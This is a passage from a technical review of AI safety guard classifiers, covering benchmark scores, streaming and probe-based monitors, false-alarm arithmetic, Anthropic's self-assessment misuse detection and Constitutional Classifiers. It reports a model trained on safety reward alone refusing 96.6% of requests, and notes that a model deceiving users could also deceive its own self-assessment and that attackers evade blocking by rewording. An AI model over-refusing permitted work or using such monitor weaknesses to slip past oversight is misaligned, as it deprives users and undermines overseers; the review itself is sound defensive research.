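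In an April 2026 comparison, Kavumba and colleagues give average F1 scores of 81.4 for WildGuard, 70.5 for Llama Guard 3, 68.9 for Llama Guard 4 and 62.3 for the smaller ShieldGemma. They took these scores from published results, and they match those the Qwen team had reported six months earlier. In November 2026, Lenin and colleagues added newer guards to the same comparison.

| Guard | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest-Response | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
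|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 60.4 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 86.3 | 70.8 | 49.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Shieldstral-3B | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
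| Qwen3Guard-4B | 86.7 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 92.7 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B, streaming) | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |

The best open guards of late 2026 score on average only about two points higher than WildGuard did in 2024. They are much smaller, though, and size seems to matter little. Qwen3Guard averages the same score with 8 billion parameters as with 4 billion, and Llama Guard 4 does worse than its smaller predecessor on five of the six datasets.

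HaloGuard's joint first place deserves less weight because Lenin and colleagues used these six datasets to develop it. They sorted an earlier version's errors on the datasets into types and generated new training examples of each type. They kept the test responses out of the training data, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of case that the tests contain. They also chose its thresholds on the same data. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each dataset and tested on the other, the average fell only slightly, to 83.3, but this doesn't correct for the training examples. Qwen3Guard's score is probably better evidence of how a guard would do on new text.

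Even with these advantages, HaloGuard missed 19.5% of the unsafe responses in the six datasets combined and flagged 14.3% of the safe ones.

Scores can drop sharply outside English. PolyGuardPrompts contains the same conversations in 17 languages. On its responses, WildGuard's F1 is 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard-4B stays between 76 and 79 in the nine languages that its report lists separately. A multilingual version of HaloGuard has a higher average, 83.1, but scores only 64.2 in Hindi. It misses 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

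A model's written reasoning is also difficult for many guards, because it is long and informal. The Qwen team had people label a set of reasoning traces and answers. On this set, Qwen3Guard-4B scored 84.0, WildGuard scored 71.4 and Llama Guard 4 scored 59.3. HaloGuard's training data contained only final answers. An operator who shows users the reasoning should check that the guard works on it.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, compared specialised guards, OpenAI's moderation service and two general models given a short classification prompt. It worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which made several of the guards, but says it carried out the analysis independently. The firm ran 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest and left the response field empty, so its rankings don't show which guard is best at checking output. The comparison is more useful for delay, which the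 firm measured one request at a time on similar hardware, except for OpenAI's service, which runs only on OpenAI's servers.

Developers also use response guards in training, where rewarding safety alone can teach a model to refuse nearly everything. The Qwen team trained a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 whenever Qwen3Guard classified its output as safe. They tested it on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts with its reasoning mode off. As measured by WildGuard, safe responses rose from 64.7% to 100%, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

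With a second reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of responses safe. Qwen3-235B, a large general model, rated only 86.5% safe. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell which judge was right, but the gap shows the risk of testing a system with a single guard.

### Judging the answer by its question

A guard can score well on these datasets even if its verdict depends little on the response. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, of which the model answered 80 and refused 20, and 100 harmless requests with safe answers. A guard that flags every response to a harmful request catches all 80 harmful answers and wrongly flags the 20 refusals. Its F1 is 89, higher than any average in the table. If the model had refused 95 of the harmful requests, the same guard would have an F1 of about 10.

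Lenin and colleagues argue that ordinary training data encourages this shortcut, because nearly every harmful response in it is harmful from the first token. In their first training set, this was true of 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe responses (97.8%). Kavumba and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of the Qwen team's test sets, where the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe was the first one in 91% of examples. A guard trained or tested on such data rarely has to detect a response that turns harmful partway through.

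To test for the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues wrote 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A guard passes only if it flags the harmful response and not the safe one. The version of HaloGuard trained on the first training set passed on 13.9% of the pairs, flagged both responses in 45.8% and flagged neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response. A guard that read the responses but made random mistakes would sometimes do so, so HaloGuard was probably relying on the request, which was the same for both responses.

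That same guard averaged 72.8 on the six datasets, more than either version of Llama Guard. The average hid the problem, which showed in its scores of only 68.0 on XSTest-Response and 58.9 on WildGuardTest, two datasets where safe answers to alarming requests are common. These two datasets are more informative than the others for evaluating an output check.

The pairs are limited evidence. Lenin and colleagues generated them with the same process as their later training data and report results only for their own guards, which judge text as it appears. Guards that wait for the whole response may rely on the shortcut less. Anyone can check this by deleting the responses from a test set and running the guard again. If its F1 hardly falls, either the guard isn't using the responses or the test doesn't require it to.

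### Rare harm and the choice of threshold

Between 17% and 57% of the responses in the six datasets are unsafe, far more than in real traffic, where even a much more accurate guard than HaloGuard 2.0 can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that detects 95% of harmful exchanges and has a false-positive rate of 0.05% raises 95 correct flags and 500 wrong ones. Only 16% of its flags are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the guard's recall is $r$ and its false-positive rate is $f$,

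$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example, half the flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

Running several guards makes this harder. If each of ten guards checks for one kind of harm and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, together they could raise up to 5,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges.

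A guard's score is also easy to misread as the chance that a response is harmful. Suppose half the responses in a guard's training data were harmful, and a score of 0.95 was right 95% of the time on such data. The odds of harm were then 19 to 1. In traffic where only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the odds for an otherwise similar response are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{1}{9{,}999} \approx 0.0019$$

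so the chance of harm is about 0.2%. A default threshold of 0.5 therefore has no special meaning in a real product.

It is better to base the threshold on how many false alarms staff can review. Suppose they can read 500 wrong flags per million exchanges. The operator runs the guard on a large sample of real traffic, and staff read the highest-scoring exchanges and remove the harmful ones, since the few harmful exchanges in the sample will be among them. The operator then sets the threshold at the score that 0.05% of the harmless exchanges exceed, and measures recall at that threshold on a separate set of harmful responses. If recall is too low, the operator needs a better guard or more reviewers.

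Public datasets are too small to show that a classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.05%. To be about 95% confident of that, an operator would need roughly 6,000 harmless responses with no false alarms. HaloGuard flagged 912 of the roughly 6,400 harmless responses in the six datasets combined, though many were deliberately difficult.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that creative tools and consumer chat should favour letting safe content through, while clinical tools and child-safety systems should accept more false alarms to catch more harmful content. The acceptable rate also depends on what happens after a flag, because a false alarm that blocks an answer affects the user, while one that leads to a review mainly takes up staff time.

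A review at Anthropic shows how few flags a general model can raise on real traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human messages for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, about nine per million chats. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate safety testing. That left 62, few enough for staff to read them all, and they found no clearly concerning misuse. The search covered requests rather than responses, and the small number of flags doesn't show how much the model missed.

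### When the model assesses its own conversation

A separate guard has to process the whole conversation again, which takes a lot of compute when the conversation is long. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less compute, which Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies, the software adds a short instruction for the same model to assess the conversation. The model's intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

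The assessment records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. Self-assessment is therefore a check for misuse by the user, and it can flag a conversation even when Claude's answer was safe.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harm that both overlooked doesn't count as a miss.

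Self-assessment detects misuse but does not block the reply. A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking, since it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. Self-assessment is more useful for finding accounts with many flags. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team.

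A simple calculation supports this approach. If an ordinary account has 50 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of five or more flags in a day is about one in 7,000. An account with ten harmful conversations a day, each with a 78% chance of detection, would get at least five flags on 99% of days. In practice false flags cluster, because a customer such as a security company asks about hacking all day. According to the news report, Anthropic can add a note about authorised work to the instruction, so that the model flags only activity outside that work.

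凤凰网 also reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation, while some separate classifiers need almost a quarter of the system's computing power. In a test of four model sizes, again at a false-positive rate of 1%, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. This supports the argument that misuse detection improves with general ability. When Anthropic left all examples of fraud or cyberattacks out of the training data, recall on those harms hardly fell.

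Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a blocking filter, but according to the news report, this reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which message was blocked and try another wording. They don't get this feedback when the check runs silently. One search found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

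Claude learned to write these assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may share that model's blind spots. The method is also poorly suited to detecting Claude's own misconduct, because a model that deceived the user in its reply could also deceive Anthropic in the assessment.

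## Classifiers that judge a response while it is being written

An operator who checks only the complete response must either make users wait or show them unchecked text. At 50 tokens per second, users would wait 12 seconds for a 600-token answer. A streaming classifier checks the response during generation, so the operator can show text as the model writes it and stop the response partway if the classifier flags it.

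Judging a response before it is complete gives the classifier less evidence. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response containing the words "how to overdose". A classifier that stops the text at "overdose" does so before the words that show the sentence is about prevention.

### Labels for unfinished text

Safety datasets usually have one label per response, but a streaming classifier has to judge every beginning of that response. Copying the label of the whole to all its beginnings would mark openings such as "I" or "The" as harmful whenever a harmful text starts with them, as Kavumba and colleagues point out. (Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do learn from such labels, with a loss function adapted to them.)

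An operator could instead take a guard trained on complete responses and run it on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model in *From Judgment to Interference*. On complete responses, the model caught 92.3% of harmful ones and passed 93.3% of harmless ones. When it ran after every token, it caught 98.4% of harmful responses but passed only 63.2% of harmless ones.

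A guard that ignored the response and flagged every answer to a harmful request would perform almost identically on this dataset. By calculation from the dataset's composition, it would catch 98.8% of the harmful responses and pass 62.5% of the harmless ones. After a token or two, the model has little to judge except the request, so it was probably relying on that.

### Labelling each word

Li and colleagues therefore built FineHarm, a dataset with a label for every word, and used it to train a classifier called the Streaming Content Monitor. They began with 43,628 responses, some from the WildGuard dataset and some from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1. A language model labelled each sentence. The team kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if all its sentences were harmless. This left about 29,000 pairs of requests and responses.

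Within each harmful sentence, software labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other words as harmless. In the threat "I will burn your house", it would label "burn" and "house" as harmful, but not "your". This is crude, since the word "house" is harmless in itself. The team chose this method after two more direct ones had produced poor labels. One used a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and the other selected words to which an uncensored model assigned a much higher probability than its safety-trained counterpart did.

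The monitor scores each new token, using the request and the response so far. During training, a second scorer also judges the whole response from its last token. If $c_{\text{whole}}$ is that score and $c_{\max}$ is the highest score of any single token, an extra loss term is

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{whole}} + c_{\text{whole}}\, c_{\max}\right)$$

When the whole response scores 0.9, the loss is 1.66 if the highest token score is 0.1, but only 0.09 if it is 0.9. The term trains the monitor to find at least one harmful token in any response it scores as harmful overall. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter version's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, fell from 97.9 to 92.5. The second scorer is removed after training because the operator needs only the token scores.

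The monitor stops the response once $k$ tokens have scored above the threshold $\theta$, whether or not they are next to each other:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[c_j \ge \theta] \ge k$$

As $k$ increased, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. With the best value of $k$ up to 10, the three sizes of the monitor had macro F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9. Models of the same sizes that judged complete responses scored between 92.8 and 98.2. On average, the monitor stopped a response after processing the first 18% of its tokens.

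These results come from FineHarm's own held-out responses, and the monitor does much worse on other data. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from the Alibaba AAIG group, compares the monitor with other guards and reports that its F1 is 97.3 on FineHarm but 59.0 on XSTest's responses, where alarming words often appear in harmless answers. Labelling every noun in a harmful sentence as harmful may have contributed to the lower score.

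### Finding where the harm begins

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of the Qwen team's guard, has two output layers, or heads, on top of one language model. One head judges the user's request, and the other judges each token of the response as it arrives.

To train the response head, the team looked for the point at which each harmful response turns harmful. According to Lenin and colleagues, language models write several continuations of every prefix of the response, and the non-streaming Qwen3Guard classifies them. The shortest prefix with mostly unsafe continuations marks a candidate point, which another language model confirms. Tokens before this point count as safe and all later ones as unsafe or controversial. In use, the guard acts only after classifying two tokens in a row as unsafe.

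The streaming versions can act before the response is finished, with a modest loss in score. On the six English datasets that most papers use, they average 78.8 to 81.0 in strict mode, 2.5 to 3.2 points below the non-streaming versions of the same size.

HaloGuard 2.0 also learns from turning points. If the harm begins at token $o$, the label for token $t$ is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < o \\ 1 & t \ge o \end{cases}$$

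In the first round of training, the 16 tokens on either side of the point where a response turns from safe to unsafe count five times as much as the others. This is meant to teach the guard when to act as well as whether to act.

The first version had few examples of responses that turn from harmless to harmful, and it mostly judged the request. Lenin and colleagues corrected this with 106,043 new responses. Each safe response is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same request with similar vocabulary and length. In about half of the unsafe responses, the harm follows a harmless opening such as a caveat or a refusal. The harmless and harmful parts were written separately, so the exact point where the harm begins is known.

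Two earlier attempts show why the twins must match so closely. In one, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe twins. This halved the false-positive rate, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. In the other, different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. The share of pairs the guard judged correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on the six public datasets rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise the two models' writing styles.

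Training on the new responses also made the guard worse in other ways. In an earlier round, the retrained guard scored 69.1 on the six datasets, below the first version's 72.8. The team then averaged the two guards' parameters, which kept most of the correction and restored the range of the scores. The released guard raises 38% fewer false alarms on the six datasets than the first version.

The English version of HaloGuard stops a response if any token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. With scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.72, it would stop at the fifth token. The higher threshold is meant to catch very short harmful answers, which a rule that requires a long run of flagged tokens would always miss.

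### Forecasting the rest of the response

StreamGuard, the guard that Kavumba and colleagues built, estimates how harmful the finished response is likely to be. To create its training labels, four language models each write four continuations of a partial response. The non-streaming Qwen3Guard then gives each completed text a harm score between 0 and 1. If $s_m$ is the score with continuation $m$, the target for the partial response is the average:

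$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} s_m$$

If 12 continuations score 1 and 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. An opening such as "The" usually gets a low target, even if the actual response is harmful. For the last token, the target is the label of the whole response.

StreamGuard learns to predict these values, so it doesn't have to sample anything while the user waits. The training labels take a lot of work to produce, but they don't have to cover every token. A version trained with labels for about one token in eight matched the main version's average F1 of 81.9. The labels are also tied to the text rather than to a particular model's tokens, so labels made for Llama could be used to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, which reached 81.3.

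StreamGuard, like Qwen3Guard-Stream, requires two flags in a row. Kavumba and colleagues compared the two guards, both with 8 billion parameters, on 813 harmful responses in which annotators had marked the unsafe sentence.

| Guard | Stopped by the end of the marked sentence | Stopped later | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

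StreamGuard missed fewer harmful responses, but this test is a poor measure of its timing. The marked sentence is nearly always the first one, and a guard that stopped every response at the second token would score 100%. The false-positive rate on XSTest is a useful check against such indiscriminate stopping, and it was similar for both guards (4.5% and 4.6%).

A forecast also depends on which model writes the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the responses in time when the continuations came from a single Llama model, compared with 85.9% when they came from a single Qwen model. Scoring each beginning by its worst continuation instead of the average raised the share to 95.1%, but also raised the false-positive rate on XSTest to 6.8%.

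Even a perfect forecast would stop some harmless responses. If 70% of the likely continuations are harmful, stopping at that point is a mistake in the other 30% of cases. An operator might accept that error rate for questions about weapons but not for medical questions.

### Checking each sentence before showing it

SentGuard holds each sentence back until it has passed the check, so the user never sees a sentence that the guard has flagged.

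Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 full and partial conversations. They cut the harmful responses mostly around the first sentence that showed signs of harm, so the training data included many examples of a response turning harmful. The labels give a verdict of safe, uncertain or unsafe, along with the kind of response, the level of risk and the harm categories. After two sentences, SentGuard had caught 88.7% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, compared with 61.3% for a version trained only on complete responses.

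The table shows how other guards did on the same dataset when they also ran after every sentence. In the last column, a harmless response counts as interrupted if the guard flagged it at any point.

| Guard | Harmful, caught by sentence 1 | By sentence 2 | By sentence 6 | Harmless, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (4B) | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 64.1% | 71.5% | 79.6% | 7.9% |
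| WildGuard-7B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 59.9% | 63.0% | 69.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 33.8% | 52.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 36.6% | 41.9% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 23.4% | 39.4% | 72.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted | 18.4% | 29.4% | 47.8% | 6.5% |

SentGuard caught 83.5% of harmful responses after one sentence. It probably uses the response and not just the request, because it interrupted few of the safe answers in WildGuardTest, many of which reply to harmful requests. Across five datasets, it caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and interrupted 7.4% of harmless ones.

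### Reading the model's internal features

The guards above run a separate language model alongside the one that writes the response. A probe avoids most of this extra computation by reading internal activations that the writing model has already produced.

In Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, the probe has 20 million parameters and a small memory that it updates after each token. Leaving out a small extrapolation step, the update is

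$$s_t = (1 - z_t)\, s_{t-1} + z_t\, \hat{s}_t$$

where $s_{t-1}$ is the old memory, $\hat{s}_t$ is the new evidence and $z_t$ sets how far the new evidence replaces the old. If one entry of the memory is 0.2, the new evidence is 1 and $z_t$ is 0.1, the entry rises only to 0.28. A single odd token therefore has little effect unless the probe has learned to treat it as decisive.

Kelp needs only one label per response, which saves the work of labelling partial text. In training, the last 10 tokens get the response's label and the first 10 always count as harmless. Extra penalties apply when the score jumps around or falls after rising. The method assumes that harm never starts in the first 10 tokens, but a threat can be shorter than that.

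The Kelp team trained and tested the probe on responses from the model it guarded. On WildGuard's prompts, 16.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses were harmful without a defence and 2.0% with Kelp. The model's score for general helpfulness fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10.

PGuard reads several layers of the guarded model and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token. People or software label segments of the training responses, and the loss uses a few positions near the end of each segment. One version of PGuard classifies each position separately, while two others keep a memory. With Qwen3.5-9B, the version without a memory had an average F1 of 79.5 on responses, compared with 83.3 and 86.0 for the other two. A separate memory helps this much even though the model's activations already reflect all the text so far.

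*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations of a guard instead of those of the model that writes the response. The guard is trained on complete responses and must detect signs of harm before it gives a verdict. *NExT-Guard* looks for these signs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

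To choose the useful ones, Fang and colleagues record each feature's highest activation in each of a set of safe and unsafe texts. They then compare the averages $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ of these values:

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

A feature whose activation averages 3 on unsafe texts and 1 on safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, has a score of 1. The method typically uses the 32 highest-scoring features. The risk at each token is the sum of these features' activations, each multiplied by its score, and the response stops when the risk passes a threshold. If two features with scores of 1 and 0.5 have activations of 4 and 2 and the rest are inactive, the risk is 5. The method needs no word or token labels, and an operator can adapt it to a new policy by choosing features again.

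Fang and colleagues also had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses. NExT-Guard's stopping points were distributed similarly to these marks, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop earlier. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that those two guards react to keywords. Judging the request would also make a guard stop early, as would forecasting harm well, though neither guard was built to forecast.

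### How false alarms accumulate

A guard that checks a response a thousand times has a thousand chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags each token of a harmless response with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Some guards check a response after every token and stop it at the first one they flag. If such a guard wrongly flags each harmless token with independent probability $q$, a $q$ of one in 100,000 would interrupt about 1% of harmless 1,000-token responses. With $q$ at one in 1,000, the guard would be right about 99.9% of harmless tokens but would still interrupt about 63% of those responses.

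The Kelp paper shows this effect with real probes. The table gives F1 on WildGuard's prompts, first when only the last token's score counts and then when any token's score can stop the response.

| Probe | Last token only | Any token |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead | 58.5 | 33.1 |
| DSA, reading every layer | 69.0 | 45.8 |
| Kelp without its special training loss | 84.3 | 50.9 |
| Kelp | 84.6 | 83.3 |

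Letting any token stop the response can't reduce recall, because the last token can still flag it, so the drop must come from false alarms. Kelp prevents nearly all of this drop by training the probe with a loss that favours consistent behaviour over the whole response.

Guards trained on complete responses wrongly flag many harmless ones when they run after every sentence. On StreamSafe, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 91.8 when it judged each response once, in full. When it ran after every sentence, it flagged 59.4% of the harmless responses at least once.

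Requiring two flags in a row helps greatly if the errors are independent. With $q$ at one in 100,000, the chance of two consecutive false flags in a 1,000-token response is about one in ten million. But neighbouring tokens share almost all their context, so a guard that wrongly flags one will often wrongly flag the next. Suppose half of all false flags are followed by another, while $q$ stays the same. The flags then come in clusters, and the chance of at least one in the response falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The chance of two in a row is about 0.25%, so requiring a second flag only halves the number of interruptions.

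The errors that matter most are probably those a guard repeats from token to token. For example, a page on how hospitals treat poisoning uses alarming words throughout, and a guard that reacts to the request will misclassify the topic at every token. Waiting for more flags won't correct this, and neither will averaging scores over neighbouring tokens, as Anthropic does.

Counting flags over the whole response also makes false alarms more likely in long responses, because the count never goes down. If a guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each token, independently of the others, and stops the response at the third flag, it stops about 8% of harmless 1,000-token responses and 76% of harmless 4,000-token ones. An operator who uses the Streaming Content Monitor's rule should test it on long responses or count only recent flags.

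Scoring a response less often gives a classifier fewer chances to raise a false alarm. PGuard can update its memory at every token but compute a score only at every tenth, which is how its developers measured its accuracy. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms by about a factor of ten, but the model could write up to nine more tokens before being stopped.

FreoStream adds a different kind of second check. When the streaming guard flags a token, a copy of the guard with extra training predicts roughly how the response will continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The response stops only if both verdicts are "unsafe". Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the guarded model, on harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen3Guard-Stream with 0.6 billion parameters led to wrong refusals for 28.4% of these requests, and FreoStream for 7.2%.

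The second check produced the improvement, since a version without it had a rate of 28.7%. Jailbreaks succeeded only slightly more often with the second check (12.5%) than without it (12.0%). These results suggest that a second check helps more when it considers new evidence than when it repeats the first judgement on one more token. However, the model keeps writing while the check runs. If the reasoning takes two seconds and the model writes 50 tokens per second, the user may read another 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

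### Delay, exposure and cost

The table lists what the developers of five guards report. The columns mix different datasets and measures, so they give only a rough idea of each guard.

| Guard | Time for checking | When it stops harmful text | Harmless responses interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor (7B) | – | After 18% of the tokens on average | 2.3% (FineHarm) |
| StreamGuard (8B) | Up to 9.5 ms per token | 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence | 4.5% (XSTest) |
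| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B) | 23.7 ms per step for 64 responses | – | 5.4% (XSTest) |
| SentGuard (4B) | 36 ms per sentence | Before showing the flagged sentence | 4.6% (XSTest) |
| PGuard | 0.8–2.3% of total time | 86.3% of catches in the first 10% of tokens | 2.3–2.8% (ordinary traffic) |

A guard that runs alongside the model causes no noticeable delay as long as it keeps up. HaloGuard's reported time is 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 responses at once. That figure is the time for one step divided by 64, so each response waits 23.7 milliseconds for its next score, and the guard can keep up with a model that writes up to about 42 tokens per second per response. With a faster model, the guard would either delay the text or fall behind and let more unchecked text through.

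SentGuard usually checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, so the check adds little delay. Yu and colleagues calculated the delay for an average response of 160 tokens, split into 16 short pieces. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the total added delay is 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second and 102.5 milliseconds at 320. These figures leave out the wait for the first sentence, during which the user sees nothing. At 20 tokens per second, a 10-token sentence takes half a second to write and a 40-token sentence takes two seconds.

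Keeping flagged text from the user requires this wait. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so a user has read roughly 75 words if the response is stopped after 18%. Those words may reveal nothing harmful if the response began with harmless remarks, but they could also contain a threat or a password. The number of tokens the user sees after the harm begins would be more useful than a percentage, which can't distinguish these cases.

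SentGuard can also release harmful text if the harm only becomes clear later. For example, three sentences may each look harmless but form a usable instruction when combined with a fourth. The buffer then holds back only the fourth sentence, after the first three have been released.

Probes add by far the least overhead. Kelp added 0.43 seconds (1.9%) to a 1,024-token response that took 22.7 seconds, and PGuard added 0.8–2.3% on a model with 122 billion parameters. A separate guard has to process the request and the whole response. Across the guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed, one decision took 24–97% of the time Llama 3 8B needs to write a token, but only 2–10% of the time the 70-billion-parameter version needs. Separate guards therefore make more sense for large models than for small ones.

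Probes on the guarded model need access to its activations, which companies that only use a model through an API don't have. Each probe is also specific to its model, so an operator who switches models has to train a new probe. The Kelp paper found that the training responses don't always have to come from the new model. A probe for Qwen3-8B did almost as well when trained on Qwen3-14B's responses, but noticeably worse when trained on Llama's.

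Stopping early also saves computation. SentGuard detected harmful responses after 5% to 27% of their tokens on average, depending on the dataset, so the model didn't have to generate the rest. The savings are small for most services because few of their responses are harmful.

False alarms are a bigger problem. On ordinary requests and conversations, PGuard flagged 2.3–2.8% of responses, depending on the version, which is too many to use it alone for blocking. Its developers suggest using it as a first filter and sending flagged text to a larger guard that can reason about it. This would also make sense for the other guards in the table.

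### Why the scores don't give a ranking

The same guard can get very different scores on what appears to be the same dataset. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B has an F1 of 64.6 on SafeRLHF in the StreamGuard and HaloGuard papers, 61.7 in Fang and colleagues' tests and 93.0 in PGuard's. A gap this large can't come from the guard itself, so the papers probably used different selections of responses or different labels.

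NExT-Guard's results show how much the setup matters for a new method. It averaged 84.3 on three sets of responses in its developers' tests, beating every other streaming guard, but averaged 63.4 on eight sets in PGuard's comparison and came last. For that comparison, PGuard's developers applied NExT-Guard to Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model, and had to choose the settings themselves because no official ones were available. Each team also had a reason to get its own method working well.

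The rules for counting a response as flagged also differ. Kavumba and colleagues require two flags in a row, the Kelp team requires only one flagged token, and PGuard's developers score every tenth token. "Early" detection can mean detection within a certain share of the response, within a certain number of sentences, or at any point before a marked sentence ends.

Comparisons within one paper are safer. Kavumba and colleagues used the same six datasets and two-flag rule as the Qwen team, so StreamGuard's average lead of 1.5 points over the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream is probably real, though small. It also seems fair to compare the XSTest false-positive rates in the table above, but the set has only 368 safe responses. The three rates correspond to about 17, 20 and 17 false alarms, which is no evidence of a difference.

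A fair test would run every guard on the same responses, many of which turn harmful only after a long harmless opening. It would set each guard's threshold so that they all interrupt the same small share of ordinary answers, and count how many harmful tokens reach the user before each guard stops the response.

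## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed test results for the classifiers that guard its Claude models, covering attacks by paid outsiders, refusal rates on real traffic and compute use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its replacement.

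Both papers are about preventing language models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The classifiers are mainly meant to block universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single way of prompting that works on most questions about these weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need many detailed answers and couldn't check them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would give little help.

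### Written rules and synthetic data

The training data comes from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing harmful and harmless content. In one chemistry example, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up production, while the harmless list includes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the harmless rules essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

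A model without safety training wrote requests in each category, then harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model filtered out refusals. Software varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and adding known jailbreak techniques. A model also generated new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The team added harmless conversations from contractors, not from Claude's users, as examples of ordinary text.

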